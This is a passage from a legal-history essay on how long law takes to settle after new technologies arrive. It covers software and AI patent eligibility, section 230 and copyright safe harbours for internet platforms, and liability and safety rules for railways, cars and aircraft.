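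The gap has widened over artificial intelligence. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that in 2025 the patent office, under its new director John Squires, made it harder for examiners to reject AI applications as ineligible. That September, a panel that included Squires set aside such a rejection of a Google DeepMind application for a way to train a model on new tasks while preserving its performance on old ones.

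The Federal Circuit had taken a stricter line in April, in *Recentive v. Fox*. Recentive held patents on using machine learning models, retrained as new data came in, to schedule live events and decide which programme each local television station should show. The court held the claims ineligible because Recentive had applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data without improving the machine learning itself. *High Court Rejects Bid To Consider Federal Circuit 1st Impression AI Patent* (Mealey's, 2025) describes the decision as a ruling of first impression. Recentive told the Supreme Court that the decision would bar many AI patents (Davis and Weld, 2025, *Justices Turn Down Machine Learning Patent Eligibility Case*), but on 8 December 2025 the justices declined to hear the appeal.

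The two positions are closer than they look, because the DeepMind application concerned a better way of training and Recentive's patents did not. Still, the office may now grant a patent that a court would later cancel.

The Federal Circuit has kept the same approach in 2026. In September it found claims on calculating profitability ineligible, reversing a trial judge who had upheld them (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*). The Supreme Court has not decided an eligibility case since *Alice*. It declined to hear another challenge in May. It refused two more on 16 November (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*).

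Congress has considered changing the rule since 2019, when Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons published a draft that would have abolished the judges' exceptions. Bills followed in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and none passed. The current bill, the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act of 2025, would also remove all the exceptions (Crane, *PERA*, 2026). The full Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the subject on 14 July 2026. Some senators strongly supported the bill, while others worried about healthcare costs (Law360, *Patent Eligibility Bill Divides Senators Over Health Costs*). Tillis was willing to adjust the bill to meet concerns about patents on genes (McDermott, *Tillis Signals Willingness to Tweak PERA Amid Gene Patenting Concerns*, 2026). The bill will lapse in January 2027, when Tillis leaves the Senate, unless Congress passes it first.

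### Did Alice settle the law?

Critics say it did the opposite. The Council for Innovation Promotion campaigns for stronger patent rights, and its paper *Congress Should Pass PERA to Fix What the Supreme Court Unintentionally Broke* (2026) argues that inventors, examiners and courts often cannot predict the outcome of the test. Judge Kimberly Moore of the Federal Circuit wrote in 2020 that her court was "at a loss" over how to apply section 101 uniformly, and a colleague had called the case law incoherent. Kaste's *This software engineer is taking Google to the U.S. Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Jeff Kohler, an engineer who sued Google, objects that the courts invalidated his patent without examining the source code he had submitted.

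Datzov and Rantanen tested the claim that eligibility rulings are unpredictable and found little support for it. The Federal Circuit thought that trial judges had reached the wrong result in 14.7% of the eligibility cases it reviewed, and the patent office in 4.5%. Its own judges disagreed about the outcome in 6.5% of these cases, slightly less often than in other patent cases (7.9%). These figures make the test look easier than it is, because guessing "ineligible" every time would also have been right in about nine appeals out of ten. A study by Matthew Sipe, which they discuss, found that the outcome depended partly on which judges heard the case. In another study, 231 patent attorneys predicted rulings on software claims. The study concluded that the test is no "beacon of absolute clarity" but is less vague than many commentators have suggested, as quoted on the patent-law blog Written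 Description (2018).

For software, the defenders are more convincing. Moore was writing about a patent on car driveshafts, and the Federal Circuit's most public split, in 2019, was over a medical test. The courts have applied the same two steps to software for twelve years. The number of eligibility decisions on appeal fell from 57 in 2017 to 18 in 2023, partly because a special procedure for challenging financial patents ended.

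The best settling date for the courts is therefore 2014, a lag of 45 years, but it is less certain than the dates for photocopying or video recorders. *State Street* also seemed secure for ten years, though *Alice* is safer because it came from the Supreme Court. Giving more weight to the patent office's guidance and the pending bill would leave the dispute open, with a lag of at least 57 years.

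| Mass adoption | First major lawsuit | First binding appeals ruling | Settling event | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1969 (uncertain) | By 1971 (Benson, against the patent office) | 1971 (for Benson, reversed in 1972) | 2014 (Alice), provisional; if still open, at least 57 years | 2010 (Bilski, after State Street had seemed to settle the law in 1998); none since 2014 |

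## Liability of internet intermediaries

American law on who is liable for what people post online took about three years to settle, compared with 45 for software patents, but parts of it have since become unsettled. An internet intermediary is a company that carries or stores other people's words, pictures and files, such as an internet provider, a message board or a social network. People harmed by a post often sue the intermediary because the author is anonymous or has no money.

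In defamation cases, judges could compare an internet intermediary to a newspaper or a bookshop. A newspaper chooses what to print, so it is as liable for a libel in a reader's letter as the letter's writer. A bookshop is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a book it sold was defamatory.

### Why moderation created the problem

CompuServe, an early online service, carried a newsletter called Rumorville that an outside company wrote and uploaded. CompuServe had no chance to read it before it went online. A competitor sued over statements in the newsletter, and in October 1991 the judge ruled for CompuServe without a trial in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc* (Leisure, 1991). He compared the service to a library or newsstand, which cannot check everything it carries. The internet lawyer Mike Godwin thought the decision might become a model, although it came only from a trial court.

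Prodigy, a rival with about two million subscribers, marketed itself as a family service and compared itself to a newspaper. Its software screened messages for offensive words, and its "Board Leaders" could delete messages that broke its guidelines. An anonymous user of its financial board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud. Stratton Oakmont, which Quartz (2026) identifies as the firm in *The Wolf of Wall Street*, sued Prodigy for $200 million.

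In May 1995, Justice Ain (1995) held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that Prodigy was a publisher, although the company had argued that nobody could read 60,000 messages a day. He agreed with the CompuServe decision and thought message boards should generally be treated like libraries, but he wrote that Prodigy's "conscious choice" to edit had exposed it to greater liability. He expected customers to pay enough for a supervised service to cover the risk.

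Under the two rulings, a service that removed nothing was legally safer than one that removed most abuse but missed some. Neither ruling bound other courts, and the Prodigy case ended in October 1995. According to *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1995), Prodigy expressed regret, and the brokerage agreed not to oppose Prodigy's request to overturn the ruling. By then the House of Representatives had voted to reverse it.

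### Section 230

Two congressmen, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, drafted the amendment, and the House adopted it by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995, ten weeks after Ain's decision. It became section 230 of the communications statute when President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act in February 1996. Its official title, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, reflects the sponsors' wish to encourage moderation.

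Under *47 U.S.C. § 230(c)-(e)* (1996), no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". An interactive computer service is almost anything that gives many people access to a server. An information content provider is anyone who helps create or develop the information. The section therefore doesn't protect a company from liability for material it helped create, so lawyers now dispute whether it covers chatbots. A separate clause protects companies that remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable. The section does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

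The wording of Section 230 left open whether a company becomes liable for a post once the victim complains. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on America Online for T-shirts with slogans mocking the attack, and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. Angry callers threatened his life, and within days he was getting a call about every two minutes. America Online removed the post, but others followed. Zeran sued, arguing that a company that has been told of a libel is liable for it, like a bookseller who knowingly keeps selling a libelous book.

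The Fourth Circuit rejected that theory in November 1997. Chief Judge Wilkinson reasoned that distributors are a kind of publisher in defamation law, so the statute protected them too. He also thought liability on notice would lead services to delete whatever anyone complained about, and would discourage them from looking for abuse themselves.

The practical argument is stronger than the textual one. Congress could have written "distributor", and Justice Thomas has since suggested that Congress left the word out on purpose. But other courts followed the Fourth Circuit. Holmes calls the decision influential in *Section 230*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, and describes how courts came to block a wide variety of lawsuits under the section.

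Judges might have solved Prodigy's original problem without Congress. In 1999 New York's highest court held, under ordinary defamation law, that Prodigy was not the publisher of messages an impostor had sent in a teenager's name. The ruling came four years after the House vote, applied only in New York, and would not have protected America Online after Zeran's complaint.

### The separate rule for copyright

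Early copyright rulings conflicted too. In 1993 a Florida judge held the operator of a small bulletin board liable for *Playboy* photographs that subscribers had uploaded, although the operator denied knowing about them. Netcom, an internet provider, faced a similar claim when Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, posted the church's texts to an online discussion group through its network. In November 1995 a federal judge in California ruled that Netcom had not itself infringed, because its computers copied every message automatically and infringement required "some element of volition or causation". But he let a claim of contributory infringement go forward, because the church had complained and Netcom had done nothing.

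The Clinton administration wanted a much stricter rule. Boyle (2008) describes a 1995 White Paper that treated internet providers as strictly liable, meaning liable for their subscribers' infringements even if they did not know about them and were not at fault. Boyle is a law professor who campaigned against the proposal, and his book, *The Public Domain*, is critical of it.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of October 1998 came out much closer to Whyte's view. It has separate safe harbours for companies that transmit material, cache it, host it or link to it. A host escapes damages if it meets these conditions:

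- It does not know of the infringing material, or of facts that make the infringement obvious, or it removes the material quickly once it does.
- It earns no money directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.
- It registers an agent to receive complaints and promptly removes what a valid complaint identifies.
- It has a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers and carries it out.

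A user can answer a complaint with a counter-notice, and the host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. Hosts have no duty to search for infringement. Within a year of Zeran's defeat, Congress gave copyright owners the kind of right he had asked for. A company can lose its legal protection by ignoring a complaint about a pirated song, but not by ignoring one about a libel.

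### Why this was fast

Boyle disputes the common belief that governments respond slowly to technology, citing the internet as a counterexample. Conflicting court rulings helped prompt Congress to act, because it was clear that Prodigy had been penalized for moderating its message boards. Conflicting rulings are not always enough, though, since the appeals courts have disagreed about music sampling for ten years without any action from Congress.

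Organised support mattered more. Online services wanted section 230, and legislators worried about pornography liked its encouragement of filtering. The people who would lose by it were future victims of defamation, who did not know they would need a lobby. Copyright had powerful interests on both sides, but they could trade. Record labels and film studios wanted a ban on breaking digital locks, and telephone companies and internet providers would accept it only in return for limits on their own liability.

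Both measures also passed as part of larger bills. Congress had been working on telecommunications reform for years, and Ain mentioned in his opinion that pending legislation might override his decision. The copyright provisions were part of a bill to implement two international treaties of December 1996. By comparison, Congress has been hearing the case for a statute on patent eligibility since 2019, but the industries disagree and no larger bill has carried the proposal through.

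Little money was at stake in 1996, which probably made agreement easier but also meant that Congress wrote the rules for message boards and web hosts. Boyle feared that established industries would write rules to suit themselves while their future competitors were too new to object. The safe harbours turned out better than he feared because the phone companies happened to want the same protection that YouTube would later need.

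### YouTube and Article 17

YouTube opened in 2005, and Viacom, which owned MTV and Paramount, sued it for $1 billion in March 2007. The suit eventually covered about 79,000 clips. YouTube had estimated from its own surveys that 75% to 80% of its streams contained copyrighted material, a share not far below Napster's. But because YouTube stored the videos and removed those that owners complained about, it could claim the safe harbour for hosts.

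The trial judge, Louis Stanton, ruled for YouTube in Viacom's copyright suit in 2010. In 2012 the federal appeals court in New York agreed with him that a host does not lose its legal protection through a general awareness of piracy, but must know about particular infringing items. It sent the case back because internal emails suggested that employees might have known about particular clips, and because deliberately avoiding such knowledge could count as having it. Stanton ruled for YouTube again in 2013, since Viacom could not show which of its clips YouTube had known about. The companies settled out of court in March 2014, while a second appeal was pending, so the 2012 ruling is the only binding precedent from the case.

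Rosenblatt and Singer find that the eight years from 2005 to 2013 were the shortest wait among their six music technologies. Business practice changed sooner, in 2007, when YouTube introduced Content ID, which no American statute requires. The system compares uploads with files that copyright owners supply and lets the owner block a match or collect its advertising revenue.

Music companies complained that the safe harbour still let YouTube pay them too little, which they called the "value gap". American bills to close the gap failed, as Rosenblatt and Singer note, but Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive holds a large sharing service itself responsible for making its users' uploads available. If the service has no licence, it must show that it made "best efforts" to get one, to keep out works that owners have identified, and to stop removed works from returning. Small services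 less than three years old have lighter duties.

Member states had until June 2021 to put the rule into national law. Poland challenged it, arguing that it would force companies to install filters that block lawful speech. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the challenge in April 2022 but held that a filter is acceptable only if it can distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. Counting from 2005, the European dispute lasted about 17 years, twice as long as the American one.

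### Congress and the courts narrow the shield

Congress first cut back section 230 in 2018. Two years earlier, an appeals court had held that the section barred a suit by three young women whom traffickers had advertised on the classifieds site Backpage when they were minors. The amendment lets victims sue websites, and states prosecute them, over certain sex-trafficking offences. Congress also declared that the section "was never intended" to protect websites that facilitate such offences. Federal agents seized Backpage, which had prompted the amendment, five days before the president signed it. Craigslist, another classifieds site, closed its personal advertisements rather than risk liability.

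The Supreme Court took up section 230 for the first time in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, whom Islamic State attackers killed in Paris in 2015, argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. In a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub made similar claims against three companies. On 18 May 2023 the justices ruled unanimously in *Taamneh* that the companies had not knowingly assisted the attack. Justice Thomas, writing for the Court, reasoned that the recommendation systems treated Islamic State videos like any others. The Gonzalez family's claims failed for much the same reason, so the Court declined to interpret section 230.

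Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from some liability for information from "another" provider. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, interpreted the law in a case against TikTok. Nylah Anderson, who was ten, had died after trying a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok recommended to her in a video of people choking themselves. The court revived much of her mother's lawsuit. The Supreme Court had recently said that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to compile and promote. The Third Circuit judges reasoned that if those choices are the platform's own speech, they are not information from "another" provider.

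The difficulty with this reasoning is that publishers have always selected and arranged other people's work, and section 230 protects companies from being treated as publishers. The Second Circuit had ruled the other way on Facebook's recommendations in 2019, and the Fourth Circuit did so in 2025. In the reasoning's favor, users of a 1996 message board had to look for posts themselves, whereas TikTok sent a dangerous video to a particular child, a situation the statute's drafters had no reason to consider.

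### The social media trials

Other plaintiffs have tried to avoid the argument about publishing. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snap over a filter that recorded how fast a user was travelling, after three young men died in a car that had exceeded 100 miles an hour. The parents argued that Snap had designed a defective product, and their claim did not depend on what anyone had posted.

Thousands of families, school districts and states have since applied that theory to features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. Meta replied that what users saw caused any injury, and that section 230 therefore applied. In November 2025, the Los Angeles County Superior Court (2025) refused to dismiss a test case on that ground. The plaintiffs' claims concern how a company chooses to present posts, which can make the same posts more or less compulsive to read. Meta's objection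 still has some force, since nobody would keep scrolling through an empty feed.

The Los Angeles plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M., started using YouTube at six and Instagram at about nine. On 25 March 2026 the jury awarded K.G.M. $6 million. According to Mealey's' *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026), this was $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. Axios' *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that TikTok and Snap settled before the verdict, and that a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before it. The judge let the Los Angeles verdict stand, and by mid-July both companies had appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

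More than 3,000 further suits are in federal court in California. Meta and TikTok tried to appeal against an early ruling there that let claims proceed. A defendant can usually appeal only when a case is over, unless it claims a right not to face trial. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Nguyen (2026) held on 10 August that section 230 gives only a defence to liability, and dismissed the appeals. The court did not rule on the merits, according to *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), a post by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs. The companies must now wait for a final judgment before they can appeal, which delays a binding answer on design claims.

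Settlements may further delay a clear legal rule. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, and a trial of their claims began in Oakland on 18 August. Eight days later Meta agreed to pay 51 states and territories up to $17.1 billion over ten years, a figure that Ortutay, Chan and Huamani (2026) round up in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*. The trial judge approved the agreement with the 29 states the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. New Mexico and Florida stayed out, and suits by individuals and school districts continue.

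In its settlement, Meta promised to limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restrictions. It will also hide their "like" counts and accept an independent auditor. These terms bind only Meta, but about $5 billion of the settlement depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections. If they do, Meta's daily limit would fall to one hour, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An industry practice could then settle the matter before any appeals court does, much as routine licensing did for music sampling.

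The Supreme Court could still intervene. In August, Meta asked it to review a Nevada decision that let the state's addiction claims proceed, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026). But Nevada joined the agreement twelve days later, so the justices may never decide the question.

### The European path

The EU gave hosts more limited protection than the US did and has changed it less. Under the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, a host is not liable for a user's illegal material if the host does not know about it and acts quickly after finding out. The rule covers defamation, copyright and hate speech alike, and member states may not require hosts to monitor everything. Zeran would probably have had a claim under this rule.

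The Digital Services Act of 2022 kept that rule almost word for word and made it directly binding across the EU. It also provides that a company does not lose the shield merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal material, which addresses the Prodigy problem 26 years after section 230 did. Most of the rest of the act concerns supervision. Companies must explain removals and let users challenge them, and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks such as harm to children's wellbeing. The European Commission can fine these platforms up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Questions about addictive design that American juries now decide case by case therefore go first to a regulator in Europe.

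### Three years, with a reopening

About one American adult in seven was online in 1995, so that is a reasonable date for mass adoption. Zeran settled the main rule for speech in 1997, and the 1998 Act settled the one for copyright. The lag of three years is the shortest so far, except for video recorders on the strictest count. Counting from 1990, when Prodigy opened and Cubby sued, would make it eight years, because the first lawsuit came before most people had the technology, as it did with the Betamax.

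The original answer has lasted well. A company that merely hosts a libel is still not liable for it in the United States, and the copyright safe harbours have stood for 28 years. The 2018 amendment clearly reopened the question, but only narrowly. The dispute over recommendations and addictive design is broader, and could reasonably count as a new case, starting when Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. On that view, the new case is still unsettled, so its lag is at least 20 years.

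| Mass adoption | First major lawsuit | First binding appeals ruling | Settling event | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1995 | 1990 (Cubby v. CompuServe) | 1997 (Zeran) | 1998 (Digital Millennium Copyright Act); for speech alone, 1997 (Zeran) | 2018 (sex-trafficking amendment); 2024 (Anderson v. TikTok); design claims still open |

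## Accident liability and safety rules for railways, cars and aircraft

The six disputes covered so far concerned copying, patents and speech. Much of the law on AI will concern injury, since families already sue chatbot companies over deaths, and AI safety statutes resemble aircraft inspection rules more than copyright law. Railways, cars and aircraft are therefore a useful check on the dates from those six disputes. They raised questions of liability (who pays after an accident) and oversight (what makers and operators must do to prevent one). Judges settled most of the liability questions case by case, while oversight needed a statute and an agency to enforce it.

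### Railways and the rise of negligence

Most legal historians think that in 1820 an American who injured someone was strictly liable, however careful he had been. By 1870 the victim usually had to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, attributes the change mainly to machines. Locomotives did far worse harm than horses or hand tools, and by the 1890s American railway accidents killed about 6,000 people a year and injured 40,000 more. Most Americans wanted railways built, and investors might have stayed away if the companies had owed damages for every injury.

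Judges also gave companies three strong defences. A victim who had been even slightly careless recovered nothing. Judges treated a worker who knew of a danger and stayed in the job as having accepted the risk. Under the fellow-servant rule, which Massachusetts adopted in an 1842 railway case, a worker could not sue his employer over a colleague's mistake.

Historians disagree about the judges' motives. Morton Horwitz called the new rules a hidden subsidy to industry, easier to defend politically than a tax. Gary Schwartz, who studied a handful of states, objected that elements of negligence law had emerged before 1830, and that judges in New Hampshire and California sometimes applied the new rules generously to the injured. Gifford answers that Schwartz left out the states that mattered most: New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania. But the leading Massachusetts decision on negligence, from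 1850, concerned a man who raised his stick to separate two fighting dogs and hit another man in the eye. Railways probably strengthened a change that had already begun.

Injury suits also came late. Legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and G. Edward White, whose work Gifford discusses, found that they surged ten or twenty years after railways and streetcars came to dominate city transport. For much of the nineteenth century, the parties to a lawsuit could not testify in it, so a victim with no other witness had little chance of winning. States began to repeal that rule in 1848, and 31 had done so by the 1880s. Lawyers also won the right to work for a share of the award, and large companies had enough money to be worth suing.

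Because the change was so gradual, any figure for the railway lag is a guess. Counting from about 1850, when the network was growing fast, to 1870 gives twenty years.

### Workers' compensation

Legislatures then removed fault from workplace accident claims. Workers and unions hated the fellow-servant rule, while employers feared that it would soon collapse and leave them facing juries. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states passed workers' compensation laws. Injured workers no longer had to prove that the employer was careless, and employers lost their three old defences. In return, workers gave up a jury trial, payment for pain and part of their lost wages.

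The new system was cheaper to run. Legal fees, court costs and insurers' expenses had absorbed 40% to 60% of what employers paid out under the old system, while lawyers received at most 5% of the workers' money under the new one. By 1917 workers were filing more than 350,000 claims a year. The change soon affected state high courts, where workplace accidents fell from 45% of tort cases in 1910 to 25% in 1920 (Marquette Law School, 2024).

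New York's top court struck down the state's first compulsory workers' compensation law in March 1911, ruling that it took employers' money when they were not at fault. Voters amended the state constitution in 1913, the legislature passed a new law, and the US Supreme Court upheld that law in 1917.

The states took a decade to copy one another once a workable bargain existed. Ogburn, the sociologist known for the idea of "cultural lag", put the wait before that bargain at about half a century.

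### MacPherson's wheel

In principle, a careless driver was liable for a car accident just as a careless coachman had been. It was harder to decide whether the maker of a defective car owed anything to the person it injured. Carmakers sold to dealers, and under a rule called privity a maker generally owed a duty of care only to the customer it had a contract with. Courts usually cited an English decision of 1842 about a mail coach that broke down and injured its driver. New York made exceptions to the rule for things such as mislabelled poison.

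Ford began selling the Model T in 1908. Two years later, Donald MacPherson was driving a Buick when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled, throwing him from the car. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and not inspected it, although a reasonable inspection could have found the fault.

MacPherson won in New York's top court in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (Cardozo, 1916). Cardozo held that a maker must take care whenever a carelessly made product is "reasonably certain to place life and limb in peril" and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests. Buick admitted a duty only to the dealer, who, Cardozo pointed out, was almost certain not to use the car. Chief Judge Bartlett dissented, arguing that the ruling went further than any earlier New York case and noting that Buick had bought 80,000 wheels from the same reputable supplier without a defect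 before this one.

Other courts were already divided. Kentucky's top court had allowed a claim against a carmaker in 1911, while a federal appeals court in New York had rejected one against Cadillac in 1915. The federal court reversed its position in 1919. Van Detta (2026), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, argues that New York's own intermediate judges slowed the rule's progress, and he describes resistance in Massachusetts and Mississippi into the middle of the century. New York adopted the rule eight years after the Model T appeared, but Massachusetts took 38 years, until 1946, and Mississippi took 58, until 1966.

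### Who had the money

Winning a lawsuit against a careless driver was often pointless because few drivers could pay. American road deaths rose to about 33,000 in 1930, yet only 27% of registered cars had liability insurance in 1929. A committee based at Columbia University studied victims with permanent disabilities and found that 79% received nothing when the driver was uninsured, compared with 4% when the driver was insured.

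In 1927, nineteen years after the Model T went on sale, Massachusetts became the first state to require car owners to carry liability insurance. No other state did so until New York in 1956. Most chose a weaker law that made owners either buy insurance or prove that they could pay damages, and 29 jurisdictions had one by 1935. Today 49 states require insurance.

The Columbia committee proposed in 1932 to treat car accidents like workplace ones, with limited payments regardless of fault. States ignored the idea for decades, then more than two dozen adopted some version of it by 1976. None has since, and several have repealed theirs because premiums did not fall as promised. In states that kept fault-based liability, insurers often behave as if fault hardly matters. H. Laurence Ross, who studied claims adjusters in the 1960s, found that most claimants who could prove a financial loss received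 something. Insurers and lawyers had worked out their own routine for paying small claims, much as record companies did for sampling, without any change in the formal rule.

### Strict liability for products

After *MacPherson*, an injured person still had to prove that the maker had been careless, which was difficult when the evidence was inside a distant factory. In 1944 the California Supreme Court decided a case about a Coca-Cola bottle that broke in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor argued that makers should pay for injuries from defective products even without proof of negligence, because they could prevent defects more easily than customers could and could spread the cost through their prices. His colleagues ruled for the waitress on narrower grounds.

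Nineteen years later, the whole court agreed with Traynor in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, which the American Museum of Tort Law's *Precedent Setting Cases* dates to 1963. A home workshop tool had thrown a piece of wood at its owner's head. Ursin's *Roger Traynor, the Legal Process School, and Enterprise Liability* presents such decisions as a judge deliberately rewriting tort law to compensate more victims. By the mid-1980s, nearly every state had adopted strict product liability.

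Strict liability reopened the question *MacPherson* had settled, but it lasted in full only for products that leave the factory different from their design. When the complaint is about the design itself or a missing warning, most courts now ask whether a reasonable change would have reduced the danger, which is close to a negligence test. Legislatures also limited claims and damages from the 1980s onwards.

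### Safety rules before the passengers came

The federal government began regulating aircraft while very few people flew. After the First World War, anyone could buy a surplus military plane and sell rides in it without a federal licence. Two events pushed Congress to act. In 1925 the Post Office gained the power to hire private airlines to carry mail, which created companies that wanted a trustworthy industry. That September the navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm, killing fourteen people. President Coolidge appointed a board on aviation policy, which recommended federal supervision.

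The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 made the Commerce Department responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, writing traffic rules and investigating accidents. American airlines carried only about 6,000 passengers that year and did not reach a million a year until the mid-1930s. The companies wanted the law because they thought the public would not fly without it and because the government was an important customer.

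Pilots and aircraft have needed federal approval since 1926, but later disasters changed who supervised them and how closely. Congress created a new aviation authority in 1938, after a crash had killed a senator, and another in 1958, after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. In 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress tightened the checks on new designs.

### Fifty-eight years for cars

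According to Pearl's *Hands Off the Wheel* (2020), Connecticut passed the first state motor vehicle law in 1901, and by 1907 state rules varied so much that motorists and carmakers were asking Congress for a single federal system of licensing and registration. They did not get one, so an industry's support for regulation is not always enough to bring it about. Pearl thinks law matters less than price and convenience when people adopt a new technology. American cities switched from horses to cars in about ten years, which supports her view of adoption, but adoption did nothing to make the cars safe.

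No federal agency set general safety standards for car design until 1966. For most of the period before then, the main legal pressure on design came from lawsuits like MacPherson's. Officials and manufacturers blamed bad drivers for accidents, and although many crashes happened each day, no single one was large enough to force a debate.

A scandal prompted the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused car manufacturers of neglecting known dangers, starting with General Motors' Corvair. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Nearly 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Congress passed the Act that summer with no votes against it, and President Johnson signed it in September.

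The act gave the government power over car design, but using that power took much longer. Regulators first proposed automatic crash protection, such as airbags, in 1969. The Reagan administration cancelled the requirement in 1981, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that it had not justified doing so. Congress made airbags compulsory for cars from the 1998 model year.

The wait for railway safety rules fell between those for cars and aircraft. Congress required automatic couplers and power brakes in 1893, some forty years after the network had begun to spread, because brakemen were losing fingers and being killed while joining wagons by hand.

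### Graham's five patterns

Graham (2012), in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes five patterns in how tort law treats new technology, drawing on cars, aeroplanes, radio and television, and Tasers.

He argues that the first lawsuits may differ from later ones and still leave lasting rules. Early car suits were often about horses. The judge in *Nason v. West* wrote in 1900 that "the horses must get used to them". The plaintiff in *Indiana Springs Co. v. Brown* (1905) said his horse had bolted from a car that was going twenty miles an hour and could be heard several hundred yards away. A 1903 Kansas statute, quoted in *McDonald v. Yoder*, required drivers to take every reasonable precaution against frightening horses. By 1912 New York had more motor vehicles than horse-drawn carriages, so these rules soon had little use, but the idea behind them lasted longer. The trial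 judge in *MacPherson* still told jurors that "an automobile is not an inherently dangerous vehicle", and Buick tried to use the distinction on appeal.

Judges also rely on analogies of form, which become outdated. For example, the mail-coach decision shaped the law on manufacturers for 74 years before Cardozo dismissed precedents from "the days of travel by stage coach". But Cardozo also compared a badly made car to a defective railway engine, and that analogy remains sound.

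Graham adds that courts find it hard to separate a new technology's unreasonable risks from its benefits. In an 1853 railway case, Tennessee's top court called for both "the most perfect safety" and rules that would not deter investors. The pattern accurately describes the judges' difficulty but does not show how long the law takes to settle.

In his account, early users have more trouble recovering damages than the mainstream customers who follow. MacPherson is a partial exception because he won, though it took six years. Air passengers fit the pattern better because a 1929 treaty capped compensation on most international flights at about $8,300 a passenger, largely to protect young airlines. Governments did not agree on a full replacement until 1999.

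The evidence best supports the last pattern, in which few people sue for a long time while victims and lawyers are unsure they can win. Car-accident suits were nearly absent from state courts in 1910, according to Marquette Law School, and the railway suits had come late too. Some suits over frightened horses came earlier, such as *Murphy v. Wait*, brought after a horse overturned a wagon and threw out a passenger, but there cannot have been many. Record labels sued Napster within seven months because they had lawyers, money and a trade association. An injured person has to discover that a claim exists and find a lawyer who will take it. A lag counted from mass adoption is therefore likely to include more years with few suits in injury law than in copyright.

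### Gifford's four factors

Gifford argues that four factors influence whether the law on a new technology moves towards negligence, strict liability, or automatic payments with limited damages: how often the technology injures people, how severe the injuries are, how hard claims are to prove, and how useful society considers the technology. Usefulness mattered most for railways, and difficulty of proof mattered most for factory workers. Difficulty of proof later mattered most for consumers too, until concern that useful products would be withdrawn from the market led the law back to negligence.

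The model accounts for the direction of each change, but Gifford concedes that more frequent or more severe injuries can push the standard either way. More victims create pressure to pay them and also make paying them more expensive. Because frequency and severity are two of the model's four factors, it would be hard to find an outcome that the model could not explain afterwards. He also treats insurance, specialist lawyers and liberal political ideas as results of technology, which makes rival explanations difficult to test.

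A bigger problem is that the four factors do not show when the law will change, though they may show where it will end up. Factory machinery was injuring workers for decades before 1911, and consumers had trouble proving negligence long before 1963. Often a political change came just before the legal one, such as employers coming to fear juries or the arrival of a judge like Traynor.

Gifford expects liability for driverless cars to come to resemble workers' compensation, because victims will struggle to show whether a vehicle, a component or the road network failed. He relied on industry forecasts that fully autonomous cars would be widely available to consumers by 2021, which was too early. Predicting when the law will settle also requires predicting when the technology will come into wide use.

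### Choosing the dates

For liability, the best comparison with the earlier disputes is the eight years from the Model T to *MacPherson*, treating the later move to strict liability as a reopening of the dispute. That figure is for a leading state, and the rest of the country took much longer. The starting date is also arguable, because only about half of American households owned a car by the end of the 1920s. Counting from then would put the ruling before mass adoption, as with the video recorder, and would shorten the wait for federal car safety rules from 58 years to about 37. Aircraft rules came roughly ten years before mass adoption on any reasonable count.

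| Question | Mass adoption | First major lawsuit | First binding appeals ruling | Settling event | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
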